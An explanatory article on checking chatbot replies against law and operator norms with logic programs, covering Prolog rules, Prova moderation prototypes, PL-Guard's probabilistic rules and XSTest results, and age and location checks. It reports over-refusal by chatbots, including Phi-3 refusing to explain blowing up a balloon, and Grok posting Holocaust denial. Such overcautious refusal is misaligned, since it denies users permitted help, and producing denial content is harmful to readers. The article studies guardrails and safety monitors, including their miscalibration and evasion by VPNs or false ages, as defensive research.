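# Checking AI chat replies against legal and ethical rules with logic programming

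## What a compliance layer does and how a logic program decides

A compliance layer is software that checks a chat message against rules before anyone sees it, then passes, blocks or changes it. Chatbot operators have a particular reason to want one, because a language model writes each reply afresh and usually no person reads it before it goes out. In one design, a language model reads the message and tags it with labels from a fixed list. A logic program, which is a set of statements from which a computer draws conclusions by proof, then combines the tags with a few details about the user to determine whether the message breaks a jurisdiction's law or a norm the operator has adopted. The logic program is useful because people can read it line by line and change one law in it without retraining a model.

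The words of a message are often not enough to decide whether it breaks a rule. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, wrote in a widely shared French post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau served for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and not for mass murder. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Corbet's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026) reported that French prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X after posts of this kind, although later posts from Grok had called the reply wrong. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that the case passed to investigating judges in May 2026 and that the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, three companies and a former chief executive of X under formal investigation, a step that comes before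 any trial.

If the same sentence had gone only to an adult in California, there would have been no question of a comparable offence. *A Hate Speech Moderated Chat Application* (Fillies, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pair of cases in which people wrote the messages. A user from California and a user from Delphi both deny the Holocaust on the same chat platform. American free speech law protects the first statement, and Greek law forbids the second. The paper adds a case that depends on age. When a fourteen-year-old in Germany joins a chatroom, the platform, under its own policy, withholds highly toxic statements for as long as the child is present. To tell these cases apart, a compliance layer must first establish what the text asserts, the user's location and age, and who else is in the conversation.

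Some laws on chatbots depend on several of these details at once. California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025 according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee gives one of its duties: the operator must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a minor, or from directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. So the duty depends on the user being in the state, on the user's age and on the kind of chat. (The wording may change. A bill to amend the same section, LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), passed a floor vote on 31 August 2026.)

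### From reply to action

Suppose a chatbot has drafted the Auschwitz reply for a reader in Greece. The layer holds the draft back and passes it to a language model, which returns a tag such as holocaust_denial. Meanwhile, the layer collects attributes, the values that describe the person or the conversation (location, age, whether minors are present). The layer sends both tags and attributes to the rulebase, the facts and rules that the logic program uses.

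The draft goes through two checks there. The legal check compares the tags with the law of the user's location. The ethical check compares them with the norms the operator has adopted, regardless of the law. In the 2024 prototype, the ethical check ignores location, so Holocaust denial counts as a violation everywhere. Each check returns a result and a reason, and the chat application acts on both. The prototype by Fillies and colleagues suppresses the message and shows the message's author a warning with the reason and brief counter-speech.

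The Californian and the Greek user therefore see the same outcome, but for different reasons. An operator that dropped its own norm against Holocaust denial would let the Californian's message through but still block the Greek user's.

### A five-line program, worked by hand

A logic program consists of facts, which are assumed to be true, and rules, which give conclusions that hold if certain conditions hold. The program below decides whether a reply may go to a user. The numbers on the left are only for reference.

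```
1  tag(reply1, holocaust_denial).
2  location(ben, usa).
3  bans(greece, holocaust_denial).
4  unlawful(M, U) :- tag(M, T), location(U, L), bans(L, T).
5  may_send(M, U) :- not(unlawful(M, U)).
```

The first three lines are facts, which state that a reply carries a tag, a user is in a place, and a country bans something. The name before each pair of brackets is a predicate, meaning a property or relation that can be true or false of whatever is inside the brackets. Lines 4 and 5 are rules. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Capital letters are variables, which can take any value but must keep the same value throughout a rule. Line 4 means that message M is unlawful for user U if M carries some tag T, U is in some place L, and L bans T. Logicians call a rule of the form "A if B₁ and … and Bₙ" a definite Horn clause, and a fact is the case where n is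 zero. Line 5 goes slightly beyond this form because its condition contains a negation.

To check whether this reply may go to Ben, we give the program the query `may_send(reply1, ben)`. The search for a proof works backwards from the conclusion to the facts.

1. The query has the same form as the conclusion of line 5, and the two become identical if M is reply1 and U is ben. Finding values that make two expressions identical is called unification. What remains to prove is the condition of line 5, `not(unlawful(reply1, ben))`.
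2. To test a negation, the program first tries to prove the statement inside it. `unlawful(reply1, ben)` unifies with the conclusion of line 4, whose conditions it then takes from left to right.
3. `tag(reply1, T)` unifies with line 1, which makes T holocaust_denial.
4. `location(ben, L)` unifies with line 2, which makes L usa.
5. `bans(usa, holocaust_denial)` is left over. The only candidate is line 3, but usa and greece are different constants, and no choice of values can make them equal. The search goes back to see whether Ben has another location or the reply another tag, finds neither, and fails.
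6. Every attempt to prove the reply unlawful has failed, so the program treats `not(unlawful(reply1, ben))` as true. The answer to the query is yes.

If we add a user in Greece, `location(anna, greece)`, and ask about Anna, the fifth step succeeds. The reply is therefore unlawful for Anna, so the negation fails and the answer is no.

The sixth step is negation as failure, in which the program treats a statement as false because it cannot prove it. This relies on the closed-world assumption, that the program contains everything relevant that is true. The assumption is harmless for a bus timetable, since a bus that is not listed does not run, but it is much stronger for law. If we add a reader in France to the five lines, the program will clear the denial for France too, although it is a crime there, because nobody has written the French ban into the rulebase. It will also clear the reply for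 a user whose location is missing. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), which puts a citizenship statute into this form, accepts negation as failure where legislation lists all the cases in which a predicate holds. The paper warns against it in other cases, because it is notoriously hard to find every legal provision that bears on a case.

A smaller problem is that negation as failure is safe only when its variables already have values. With Anna in the program, the query `may_send(reply1, U)`, meant as "which users may receive this?", returns no, even though Ben may receive the reply. The program searches for any user for whom the reply is unlawful and finds Anna, so the negation fails. A compliance layer can easily meet this condition because it always checks one particular message for one particular user.

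Prolog, a language from 1972, uses the backward search described above. It answers one query at a time and tries its rules in the order the programmer wrote them. In answer set programming, a solver computes whole sets of statements that satisfy all the rules together, rather than answering individual queries. A program may have several such sets or none. Prova extends Prolog's notation with calls to Java code and rules that react to incoming messages, so a rulebase can run as a service inside a chat system.

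### From a citizenship statute to chat messages

The idea of running a law as a program is about forty years old. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, calls the projects of the Logic Programming Group at Imperial College London the first and best known of their kind. That group produced the British Nationality Act program. The act suited the experiment because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, still free of case law. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The complete act came to about 500 rules. A demonstration system ran the roughly 150 rules on acquiring citizenship on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

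The act's first clause gives citizenship to a person born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force, if the father or mother was a British citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. This clause translates into a rule almost word for word, but later clauses required revisions. One of them depends on the section under which a person became a citizen, so the conclusion "x is a British citizen" had to become "x acquires British citizenship on date y by section 1.1". Another lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, so "parent of" needed a date too, as did every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to this trial and error for existing laws.

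The finished program could ask the user for facts it lacked. To decide whether a man named Peter was a citizen on a given day, it worked backwards to the conditions it could not settle and asked the user about them, including Peter's date of birth and his father's name. The user could type "why" to see which rule had prompted a question, and "how" to see the proof behind an answer. When the act left a vague term such as "good character" undefined, the program assumed that the term applied and included the assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Its developers stressed that they were applying rules to individual cases, not simulating legal reasoning.

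The translation went badly wrong on negation. Under the act, a newborn infant found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". This condition contains two negations, because the program must fail to show that the infant does *not* have a qualifying parent. Suppose that both are negation as failure and that nobody can identify the parents. The program cannot prove that there is a qualifying parent, so it concludes that there is none. It treats this as showing the contrary and refuses the infant citizenship, which is the opposite of the act's purpose. The fix was to make "does not have a qualifying parent" a positive statement with its own conditions, provable only once both parents are known and neither qualifies. A compliance layer has the same problem whenever a rule depends on a detail that may be missing, such as a user's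 age, so whoever writes the rule has to decide what the program should conclude when that detail is unknown.

The logic programming approach "never took hold in the industry" or in the large organizations that run legal expert systems, according to *Catala* (Merigoux et al., 2021), a paper on a newer programming language for statutes. Interest has returned with language models, which can draft formal rules from a statute. However, *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) found that nine models' versions of the same EU provisions often give different results for the same case.

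Work of this kind on chatbots began in 2019, when Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi proposed a customer service chatbot in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*. It would test its answers against ethical rules written in answer set programming. They continued the work in papers published in 2020 and 2021. One of their starting rules is that an answer is unethical if it is not correct. Further rules come from examples that a trainer has marked, such as a reply that sells a product as a healthy way to lose weight without evidence. Their work is the closest precedent for checking what a chatbot itself writes, but it was a preliminary experiment on a small set of examples, and they had not yet tested it in a real chat. It also needed a way to turn ordinary sentences into logical statements, for which the paper only cites earlier research.

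Two prototypes in Prova now use language models for that step. The 2024 system asks GPT-3.5 whether a message is hateful, how severe it is on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether it denies the Holocaust. *Scalable, Context-Aware NLP Moderation for Child Safety* (Fillies, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2025) presents the second prototype, which runs on the chat service Discord. It replaces the single score with tags in nine categories, and language models write the legal facts for each new region as users from there appear.

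Both prototypes check messages that people type, not chatbot replies, and their published results don't measure how well they would handle such replies. The 2024 compliance check could still accept a chatbot's reply without changes to its interface. It receives a location, an age, a description of the chat, a hate speech score and a marker for Holocaust denial, none of which records who or what wrote the text.

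In the prototypes, the location value is that of the person who posted the message. A chatbot isn't in Greece or California in that sense, so the operator would have to supply the reader's location instead. The tags may also be harder to get right. Grok's phrase about typhus contains no slur or threat, so a model that detects hateful language could plausibly miss it, and the rules would then have no tag to apply to.

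## Turning the text of a message into facts

A logic program cannot interpret a sentence, so a language model must first identify which predicates are true of the sentence. This step is called grounding.

The program then treats the model's answer as fact. If the model misses the denial, line 1 of the five-line program is absent and the program clears the reply for Anna in Greece. If a pupil asks why Holocaust deniers are wrong and the model tags a reply that refutes them as denial, the program withholds a lawful reply. Both proofs are valid, and reading the rules line by line would not reveal either mistake.

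### From one score to 54 labels

In the 2024 prototype, a single short prompt has GPT-3.5 label a message as hate or no-hate, rate its severity and flag Holocaust denial. Fillies and colleagues revised the prompt until the results satisfied the research group. The rules take the severity score and the Holocaust denial flag as the parameters hate_speech_score and hol. The chat application calls the compliance check only when the model labels the message as hate, so a politely worded denial labelled no-hate may never be checked against the law.

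A score from 1 to 5 is also hard to use in a legal rule, because statutes do not define hate by numeric level and the score does not distinguish a threat from a slur. The prototype's legal check therefore uses only the Holocaust flag, and the ethical check uses the score.

The nine categories of the 2025 prototype contain a fixed list of 54 labels:

| Category | Labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| hate_speech | 14 | religion, misgendering, holocaust_denial |
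| violence_or_threats | 8 | direct_threat, true_threat, doxxing |
| legal_or_policy_violation | 8 | defamation, copyright, spam |
| context_disruption | 5 | off_topic, trolling |
| harassment | 5 | repeated_abuse, brigading |
| public_safety | 4 | panic_inducing_claims, school_targeting |
| sexual_or_obscene | 4 | explicit_minor, offensive_language |
| self_harm | 3 | promotion, mocking |
| coercion_or_grooming | 3 | manipulation, emotional_blackmail |

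The tagger is Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. The same passage of the paper also mentions GPT-4o-mini. The tagger returns its labels as JSON, a text format that other software can parse. In one example from Fillies and colleagues, the sender calls a young person mature for their age, demands more pictures and threatens to show their messages to the parents. The tagger returns six labels from three categories: sexual_harassment, repeated_abuse, reputational_threats, manipulation, normalization and emotional_blackmail.

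The fixed list of labels matters because a logic program treats two constants that differ by one letter as unrelated. The paper spells one label `reputational_threat` in its text and `reputational_threats` in its schema. A rule with the first spelling would never match a tag with the second. In the prototype's evaluation, the tagger used only labels from the list, but a label from the list can still be wrong for the message.

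Some labels also depend on information the tagger does not receive. It receives one message at a time, but repeated abuse depends on earlier messages, and brigading, in which many users attack one target together, depends on other users' messages. The model attached repeated_abuse in the example anyway. The missing context would be a bigger problem with chatbot replies. "Yes, they deserved it" could be about football or a massacre, so a tagger for replies would also need the user's question.

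The new format also loses the degree that the score gave. A label is either present or absent, so the tagger cannot mark a message as probably a threat.

### Labels that already contain the verdict

Some of the 54 labels describe wording, but others are legal conclusions. The list includes both direct_threat and true_threat, and "true threat" is a term in American constitutional law for a threat that freedom of speech does not protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that true-threat cases require proof that the speaker had some understanding that the statement was threatening, although recklessness is enough. The text of a message rarely contains that proof. For a chatbot's reply, it is also unclear whose state of mind would count.

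The text of a message may also not be enough to show whether it is defamatory. *Defamation*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), lists what a claimant in the United States typically has to prove. The statement must be false and defamatory, it must have reached a third party without a legal privilege, and the publisher must have been at least negligent. Some claims also require proof of harm. A tagger that receives only the sentence "Dr Weber forged her results" cannot establish whether she did.

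If the tagger labels a message as defamation, that label is already a legal conclusion, and the rulebase has no record of how the language model reached it. A rule that makes defamation illegal then adds only a country and a citation. The label tos_violation is the most extreme example of such a label because it means that the message breaks the operator's terms of service.

The prototype's California rule on extremist symbols better separates the description of a message from the law. Its two tags record whether a message contains an extremist symbol and whether it makes a symbolic threat. Neither is necessarily illegal in California, but a symbolic threat made with an extremist symbol is, and the rule encodes this.

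Two recent German experiments tested how much this division matters. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) used 3,263 German tweets labelled for criminal insult and defamation. The labels come from a scheme of six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tweet is about a living person or a specific group and whether it is disparaging. If the tweet makes a factual claim, the scheme stops, because a court would need evidence from outside the text to decide whether it is true.

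GPT-5.5 had a macro F1 of 0.440 when the prompt contained only the numbers and titles of the legal provisions. Macro F1 is the average over both classes of a score that combines precision and recall. A simple program that copies the label of the most similar tweet scored 0.644. GPT-5.5 reached 0.716 when it answered the six questions separately and had labelled examples for each, but it is unknown how much of this gain came from the examples. Across four open-weight models, asking the questions separately gave the best average score, but the strongest of the four did better with all six in one prompt. Even in their best configurations, these models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminally relevant tweets, and more than half of the tweets they flagged were not offences.

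The second experiment, in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026), found a larger effect. It concerned incitement to hatred under section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code. A model answered yes or no for each element of the offence, such as whether the post incites hatred, whether its target is a protected group, and whether it is suited to disturbing the public peace. A fixed tree of ANDs and ORs then combined the answers. On 868 posts, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and GPT-o1 reached a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and a recall of 0.82 to 0.89. When the same models received all the elements and their definitions in one prompt and had to give a verdict, their precision was only 0.34 to 0.49.

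Part of the difference came from what von Cossel calls scope drift, in which a model confuses offensive speech with illegal speech. For example, most of the direct prompts flagged Holocaust denial, although a different subsection specifically bans it. The result calls for some caution because von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method and the labels came mainly from lay annotators. On 102 posts labelled by an expert, only nine of which were punishable, the best precision of the three models was 0.62.

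Splitting the question also means that one wrong answer can change the verdict. If an offence has three required elements and a model recognises each one independently 90% of the time, it recognises all three in only 73% (0.9³) of real cases. GPT-5 mini found 14% of the punishable posts through the tree, compared with 97% or more when asked directly. In an earlier paper, *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), the submodel for "inciting hatred" had an F1 of 0.11. The decision tree that combined the submodels scored 0.42, only slightly above the 0.39 of a model that gave the verdict directly.

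A compliance layer should use tags that a reader could check against the text, and leave the legal conclusions to the rules. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) similarly splits a policy into narrow questions, then uses small models to answer them and ordinary code to combine the answers. The 2025 prototype only partly follows this division. In its own test, about six in seven of the posts it classed as illegal were lawful.

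### Facts with a probability

A tagger that must choose between present and absent discards its uncertainty before the rules are applied. *PL-Guard*, which Chatterji, Wang and colleagues presented in August 2026, keeps that uncertainty. It checks a user's request together with the chatbot's reply, so in this respect it is closer to the chatbot case than the Prova prototypes are. Its rules cover harmful help and needless refusals, but not location or age.

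For each predicate, PL-Guard gives a language model the request, the reply and a description of the predicate, and tells it to answer True or False. It does not wait for a written answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and PL-Guard reads off two of them:

```
p = q(True) / (q(True) + q(False))
```

If True has a probability of 0.30 and False 0.10, the predicate gets 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The formula ignores the remaining 0.60, which belongs to other tokens. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 would also give 0.75, even though the model would then be very unlikely to answer True or False.

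These numbers go into ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can carry probabilities. The smallest of PL-Guard's policies has four predicates and two main rules. With shortened names and made-up probabilities, it looks like this:

```
0.8::harmful_request.
0.6::harmful_instructions.
0.1::benign_context.
0.2::refusal.
unsafe_compliance :- harmful_request, harmful_instructions.
over_refusal :- benign_context, refusal.
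```

ProbLog treats each of these facts as an independent coin toss. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the outcomes in which the rules prove it.

PL-Guard compares the probability of each rule with a threshold, which is 0.5 in the experiments. If any rule for unsafe compliance exceeds the threshold, the recommended action is refuse_or_rewrite. Otherwise, if a rule for over-refusal exceeds it, the action is answer_helpfully. If no rule does, the action is preserve_or_answer, which keeps the draft. The chatbot then writes the final reply from a prompt that contains the rule probabilities and the action. It can ignore the recommendation, whereas the Prova prototypes delete or suppress a message themselves.

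In the program above, unsafe compliance needs both a harmful request and harmful instructions, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is below the 0.5 threshold, and the draft passes. If the tagger had to label each fact true or false, it would have labeled both true, and the same rule would have stopped the draft. Each condition added to a rule raises the probability that each fact needs for the rule to trigger. Two equally likely facts must each exceed about 0.71, and three must each exceed about 0.79. Someone who splits one predicate into two for clarity may therefore make the rule harder to trigger without noticing.

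Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the facts are independent, which is doubtful here because a model that misreads one slang word may get both the request and the reply wrong. With the same two probabilities, the chance that both facts are true can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on how they are related, and the threshold lies in the middle of that range.

When several rules lead to the same conclusion, its probability grows. Suppose ten independent rules each have a probability of 0.1. The chance that at least one of them holds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65, which exceeds the threshold although each rule is far below it. A longer policy would then block more replies merely because it has more rules. (PL-Guard's rules share predicates, so their actual combined probability is lower than this calculation gives.) To avoid this effect, Chatterji and colleagues use only the probability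 of the strongest rule, which is 0.1 in this example. The drawback is that weak evidence never accumulates. Ten independent rules at 0.45 would make a violation almost certain, yet PL-Guard would keep the draft.

An earlier guardrail, *R²-Guard* (2024), fed probabilities for categories of unsafe content into a graphical model that encoded safety rules. The five-line program could use probabilities too. If the tag holocaust_denial had a probability of 0.7, the reply would be unlawful for Anna with probability 0.7 and for Ben with probability 0, because no ban applies to Ben whichever tags the text receives.

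### PL-Guard's results on XSTest

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts. Of these, 200 are unsafe and 250 are safe but often sound dangerous, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, wrote all the replies and did the grounding.

The experiment compared four methods. The first was the base model with no guardrail. The second, policy prompting, put the written policy before the user's request. The third used Phi-3 as an LLM judge of its own draft, which it then revised. The fourth was PL-Guard with 16 predicates. A different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored the final replies. Unsafe compliance is the share of unsafe prompts that received harmful guidance, and over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that the chatbot refused or answered with needless limits.

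| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Seconds per prompt (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.29 ± 3.03 |
| Policy prompting | 0.0% | 33.2% | 14.83 ± 3.06 |
| LLM judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.39 ± 11.06 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.43 ± 4.23 |

On whole prompts, PL-Guard let through one unsafe reply and the judge let through twelve. But PL-Guard refused or limited 36 safe requests, compared with 13 for the judge. The judge made fewer mistakes overall, so PL-Guard is the better choice only if one harmful answer is worse than about two needless refusals or limits. Chatterji and colleagues regard unsafe compliance as the more serious failure. Both methods took more than twice as long as the unguarded model on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

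A second test varied the size of the policy:

| Predicates | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Seconds per prompt (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 16.4% | 25.92 ± 4.56 |
| 8 | 1.5% | 16.0% | 25.74 ± 5.11 |
| 16 | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.43 ± 4.23 |
| 24 | 0.5% | 14.4% | 32.48 ± 4.86 |

Adding predicates improved the results up to 16 predicates, but not beyond. The differences are small. Going from 4 predicates to 16 prevented three unsafe replies and five needless refusals. The team wrote these policies for XSTest, with help from GPT-5.5, and included a predicate for figurative language, which is one of the things the benchmark tests. The rules might do worse on requests they weren't written for.

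The record of each decision is more persuasive than the totals. In one case, Phi-3 first refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The grounding step gave 0.867 to "the reply refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign", which multiply to about 0.539. That score put the over-refusal rule above the threshold, and the chatbot then answered the question.

In another case, a user wanted an official record about someone else. The model gave "harmful request" a probability of 0.060 and "harmful reply" 0.107, so the probability of unsafe compliance was 0.006. PL-Guard kept the draft, and the final reply directed the user to the right government office. The evaluator counted this as unsafe, although Chatterji and colleagues consider the benchmark's label debatable. They trace the result to the predicates, none of which covers other people's records or the user's authorisation. The arithmetic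 was correct, and the source of the mistake would have been much harder to find if a judge had given only a one-word verdict.

### Whether the numbers are probabilities

This arithmetic assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that predicates scored 0.8 are true in about eight cases out of ten. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not calibrated. The formula starts from the likelihood of the next token, and *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) argues that such numbers need a correction before they can be used in logical formulas as probabilities of events.

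Measurements on similar systems suggest that the errors are large. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the same two-token formula to examine nine guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe messages. They measured the average gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy. Even the lowest average gaps were 14.4 percentage points for user requests and 11.4 for replies, and the models tended to be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, a newer model and one of the strongest classifiers the paper compared, still gave unreliable confidence scores.

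The score also depends on how the question is worded. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, put the same safety question to seven models in 15 different wordings. The score for a single input had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. The models judged images as well as text, so the figures may differ for chat replies. In the example above, raising one fact's value from 0.8 to 0.84 would raise the product from 0.48 to 0.504 and reverse the decision.

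A stronger grounding model that reasons before it answers could make the scores less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. If scores like these are used as the probabilities of facts, a probabilistic program gives the same answers as an ordinary one. A guard that returned only a label was well calibrated, with an average calibration gap of 4.3 points. Asking the model to state a probability in words may also make the scores more useful. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that when models compared pairs of answers, stated probabilities had an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token scores.

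An operator with labelled examples can fit a correction to the scores. Chatterji and colleagues propose this as future work, with separate corrections for high-risk predicates. Such corrections may not transfer to new material. Weng and colleagues found that one well-chosen wording with a fitted correction was best on the dataset that supplied the examples, but on a second dataset a corrected average over all 15 wordings did better for six of the seven models. Averaging without labelled examples also helped, and three wordings gave 60% of the improvement in probability quality that all 15 did. With 54 labels and one question per label, three wordings would take 162 short queries per reply, whereas the 2025 prototype calls its tagger once.

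## Where location, age and chat context come from

The rules need attributes such as location and age as well as tags. In the five-line program, Ben may receive the reply because line 2 puts him in the United States. The program treats both that line and the tags as true, so an error in either can reverse the verdict. Tagging mistakes are mostly accidents, but users can benefit from giving a false age or country.

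### Location

Both Prova prototypes rely on a location that the user supplies. When someone joins the Discord server of the 2025 prototype, the system assigns them a temporary "Quarantine" role and asks for their name, country of origin and age in a set format. It derives a region from these details and uses it to choose which law applies to that person's messages. Fillies and colleagues do not describe any check on what the user enters.

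The system may apply the wrong law even when users honestly say where they come from, because criminal law depends mostly on where people act. If a Greek student in Los Angeles names Greece, the system applies Greek law. The 2024 prototype has the same weakness, since it stores a "location of origin" and passes it to the rules as `user_location`.

A country can also be too coarse as a location. The prototype's rule on symbolic threats with extremist symbols applies to `california`, so a newcomer recorded only as `usa` would not trigger it. More state-level rules may follow. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states.

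An operator can instead estimate location from the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, using databases that map ranges of addresses to places. Chatbot companies often have this information already. For example, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a third-party summary, lists location derived from IP addresses among the data that Anthropic collects automatically. The estimate is of the connection's current location, which is usually more relevant to the legal question than the user's country of origin.

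A virtual private network (VPN) defeats this method by sending the user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the operator sees the server's address instead of the user's. After Louisiana and other US states required age checks on pornography sites, some users turned to VPNs to hide their location, according to research cited in Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025).

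Suppose Anna, in Athens, connects through a server in Los Angeles. The layer records `location(anna, usa)`, the search for a ban fails as it did for Ben, and the program clears a reply it should have blocked. If Ben connects through Athens, the layer withholds a reply he may lawfully read. Most deliberate errors will be like Anna's, because few people disguise their location to see less. An operator could compare the stated country with the network location and treat a mismatch as a warning, but the rulebase would then need a rule for users whose location is unknown.

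### Age

The 2025 prototype collects an age but doesn't use it in the legal check. Its chat system sends the checker the message, an identifier and a location, and the legal facts don't include an age. A fourteen-year-old and a forty-year-old in the same country therefore get the same verdict for the same message, even though the system is meant for child safety. The 2024 compliance check accepts a `user_age`, but its published legal rules don't use it.

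Stated ages are easy to falsify, and a child may lie to get adult replies. If a child gives an adult age, the program cannot prove `minor(User)`, so the rules that protect minors don't apply. Associated Press' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) makes the same point about Meta's legal settlement on child safety: even the best protections do little if the company can't tell which users are children.

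The largest chatbot providers no longer rely on the stated age alone. OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. The system classifies users as under 18 or adult, and the classification can change later. It can treat an account as a minor's even if the user gave an adult date of birth. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies the protections for minors.

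Since August 2026, ChatGPT users who state an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, have been getting a separate version of the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A wrong age category therefore changes how the model writes its replies, before any compliance layer checks them.

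OpenAI's help page gives no error rate and says only that its age prediction "is not perfect". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system at times mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would give about 12 million minors adult settings. The system may have improved since then.

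The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported on adults who were given the version for teenagers. Even a low rate of this error affects many people, because most users are adults. Suppose that one user in ten is a minor, that the system misses 12% of minors, and that it wrongly flags 5% of adults (the first and last figures are made up). Among 1,000 users, it would flag 88 of the 100 minors and 45 of the 900 adults, so about a third of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would also flag more adults.

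An adult whom ChatGPT has wrongly classified as a minor can correct this through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI either a date of birth or an age prediction, so the result can still be an estimate. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting the account's age. If a child later uses a parent's verified account, the child's behaviour would no longer trigger the protections for minors.

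Kroeber-Riel (2025), in *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe*, writes that Google has estimated users' ages in Europe since 2020 and keeps basic protections in place until it is confident that a user is an adult. If a user claims to be 18 or older, a model checks the claim against account information. For mature content, Google may then ask for a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. In the United States, the signals Google uses to estimate age include past searches and the categories of YouTube videos a user has watched, according to its *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*. For children under 13, or another age in some countries, Google lets a parent decide whether the child can use its Gemini chatbot.

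Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, and on phones it relies partly on age data from app stores. Laws in some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with app developers. The Claude app blocks anyone the store identifies as under 18, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. Anthropic cannot correct a mistake in the store's record, and in a family account a parent may have entered the age. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reported a policy change that also lets Anthropic ask for a government document "in certain circumstances".

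Microsoft labels an account "unverified" if its owner does not complete an age check. A third value like this, alongside "adult" and "minor", suits a logic program well because the rules can then treat a person of unknown age differently from a proven adult. McConvey (2026) reported in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* that new Californian laws now require age checks for chatbots. Operators will need this distinction more often as such checks spread.

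### Fourteen in Germany

An age category such as "under 18" is useful only if the rule has its boundary at 18. German law also has a boundary at 14, which the 2024 paper misstates. In its example of the fourteen-year-old who joins a chatroom, Fillies and colleagues write that Germany considers a person a child "at the age of 14 and younger". Section 1 of the Youth Protection Act (*Jugendschutzgesetz*, 2002) defines children as people under 14, and adolescents (*Jugendliche*) as people who are 14 but not yet 18. The *JMStV*, the treaty between the German states that protects minors in broadcasting and online media, uses the same definitions.

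In a rulebase, the difference is a single character:

```
child(U) :- age(U, A), A < 14.     % the statute
child(U) :- age(U, A), A =< 14.    % the 2024 paper
```

The sign `=<` means "at most", and a rulebase would contain only one of the two lines. Suppose the platform also has this norm:

```
withhold(M, U) :- child(U), tag(M, highly_toxic).
```

Suppose Lena is 14 and a highly toxic message arrives. The statute defines a child as someone under 14, so the program does not treat Lena as a child and the norm does not apply. The paper's definition includes 14-year-olds, so the program withholds the message. The definitions differ only at age 14, so a developer who tested only ages 13 and 15 would miss this.

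The paper's age boundary would not make the platform's conduct unlawful, because an operator may choose to protect fourteen-year-olds. But a warning that cited the German definition of a child would give users a false reason, and reusing the predicate in the legal check would introduce a legal error. If the operator means to protect everyone under 18, the norm should use `minor(U)`, and the boundary at 14 would no longer matter.

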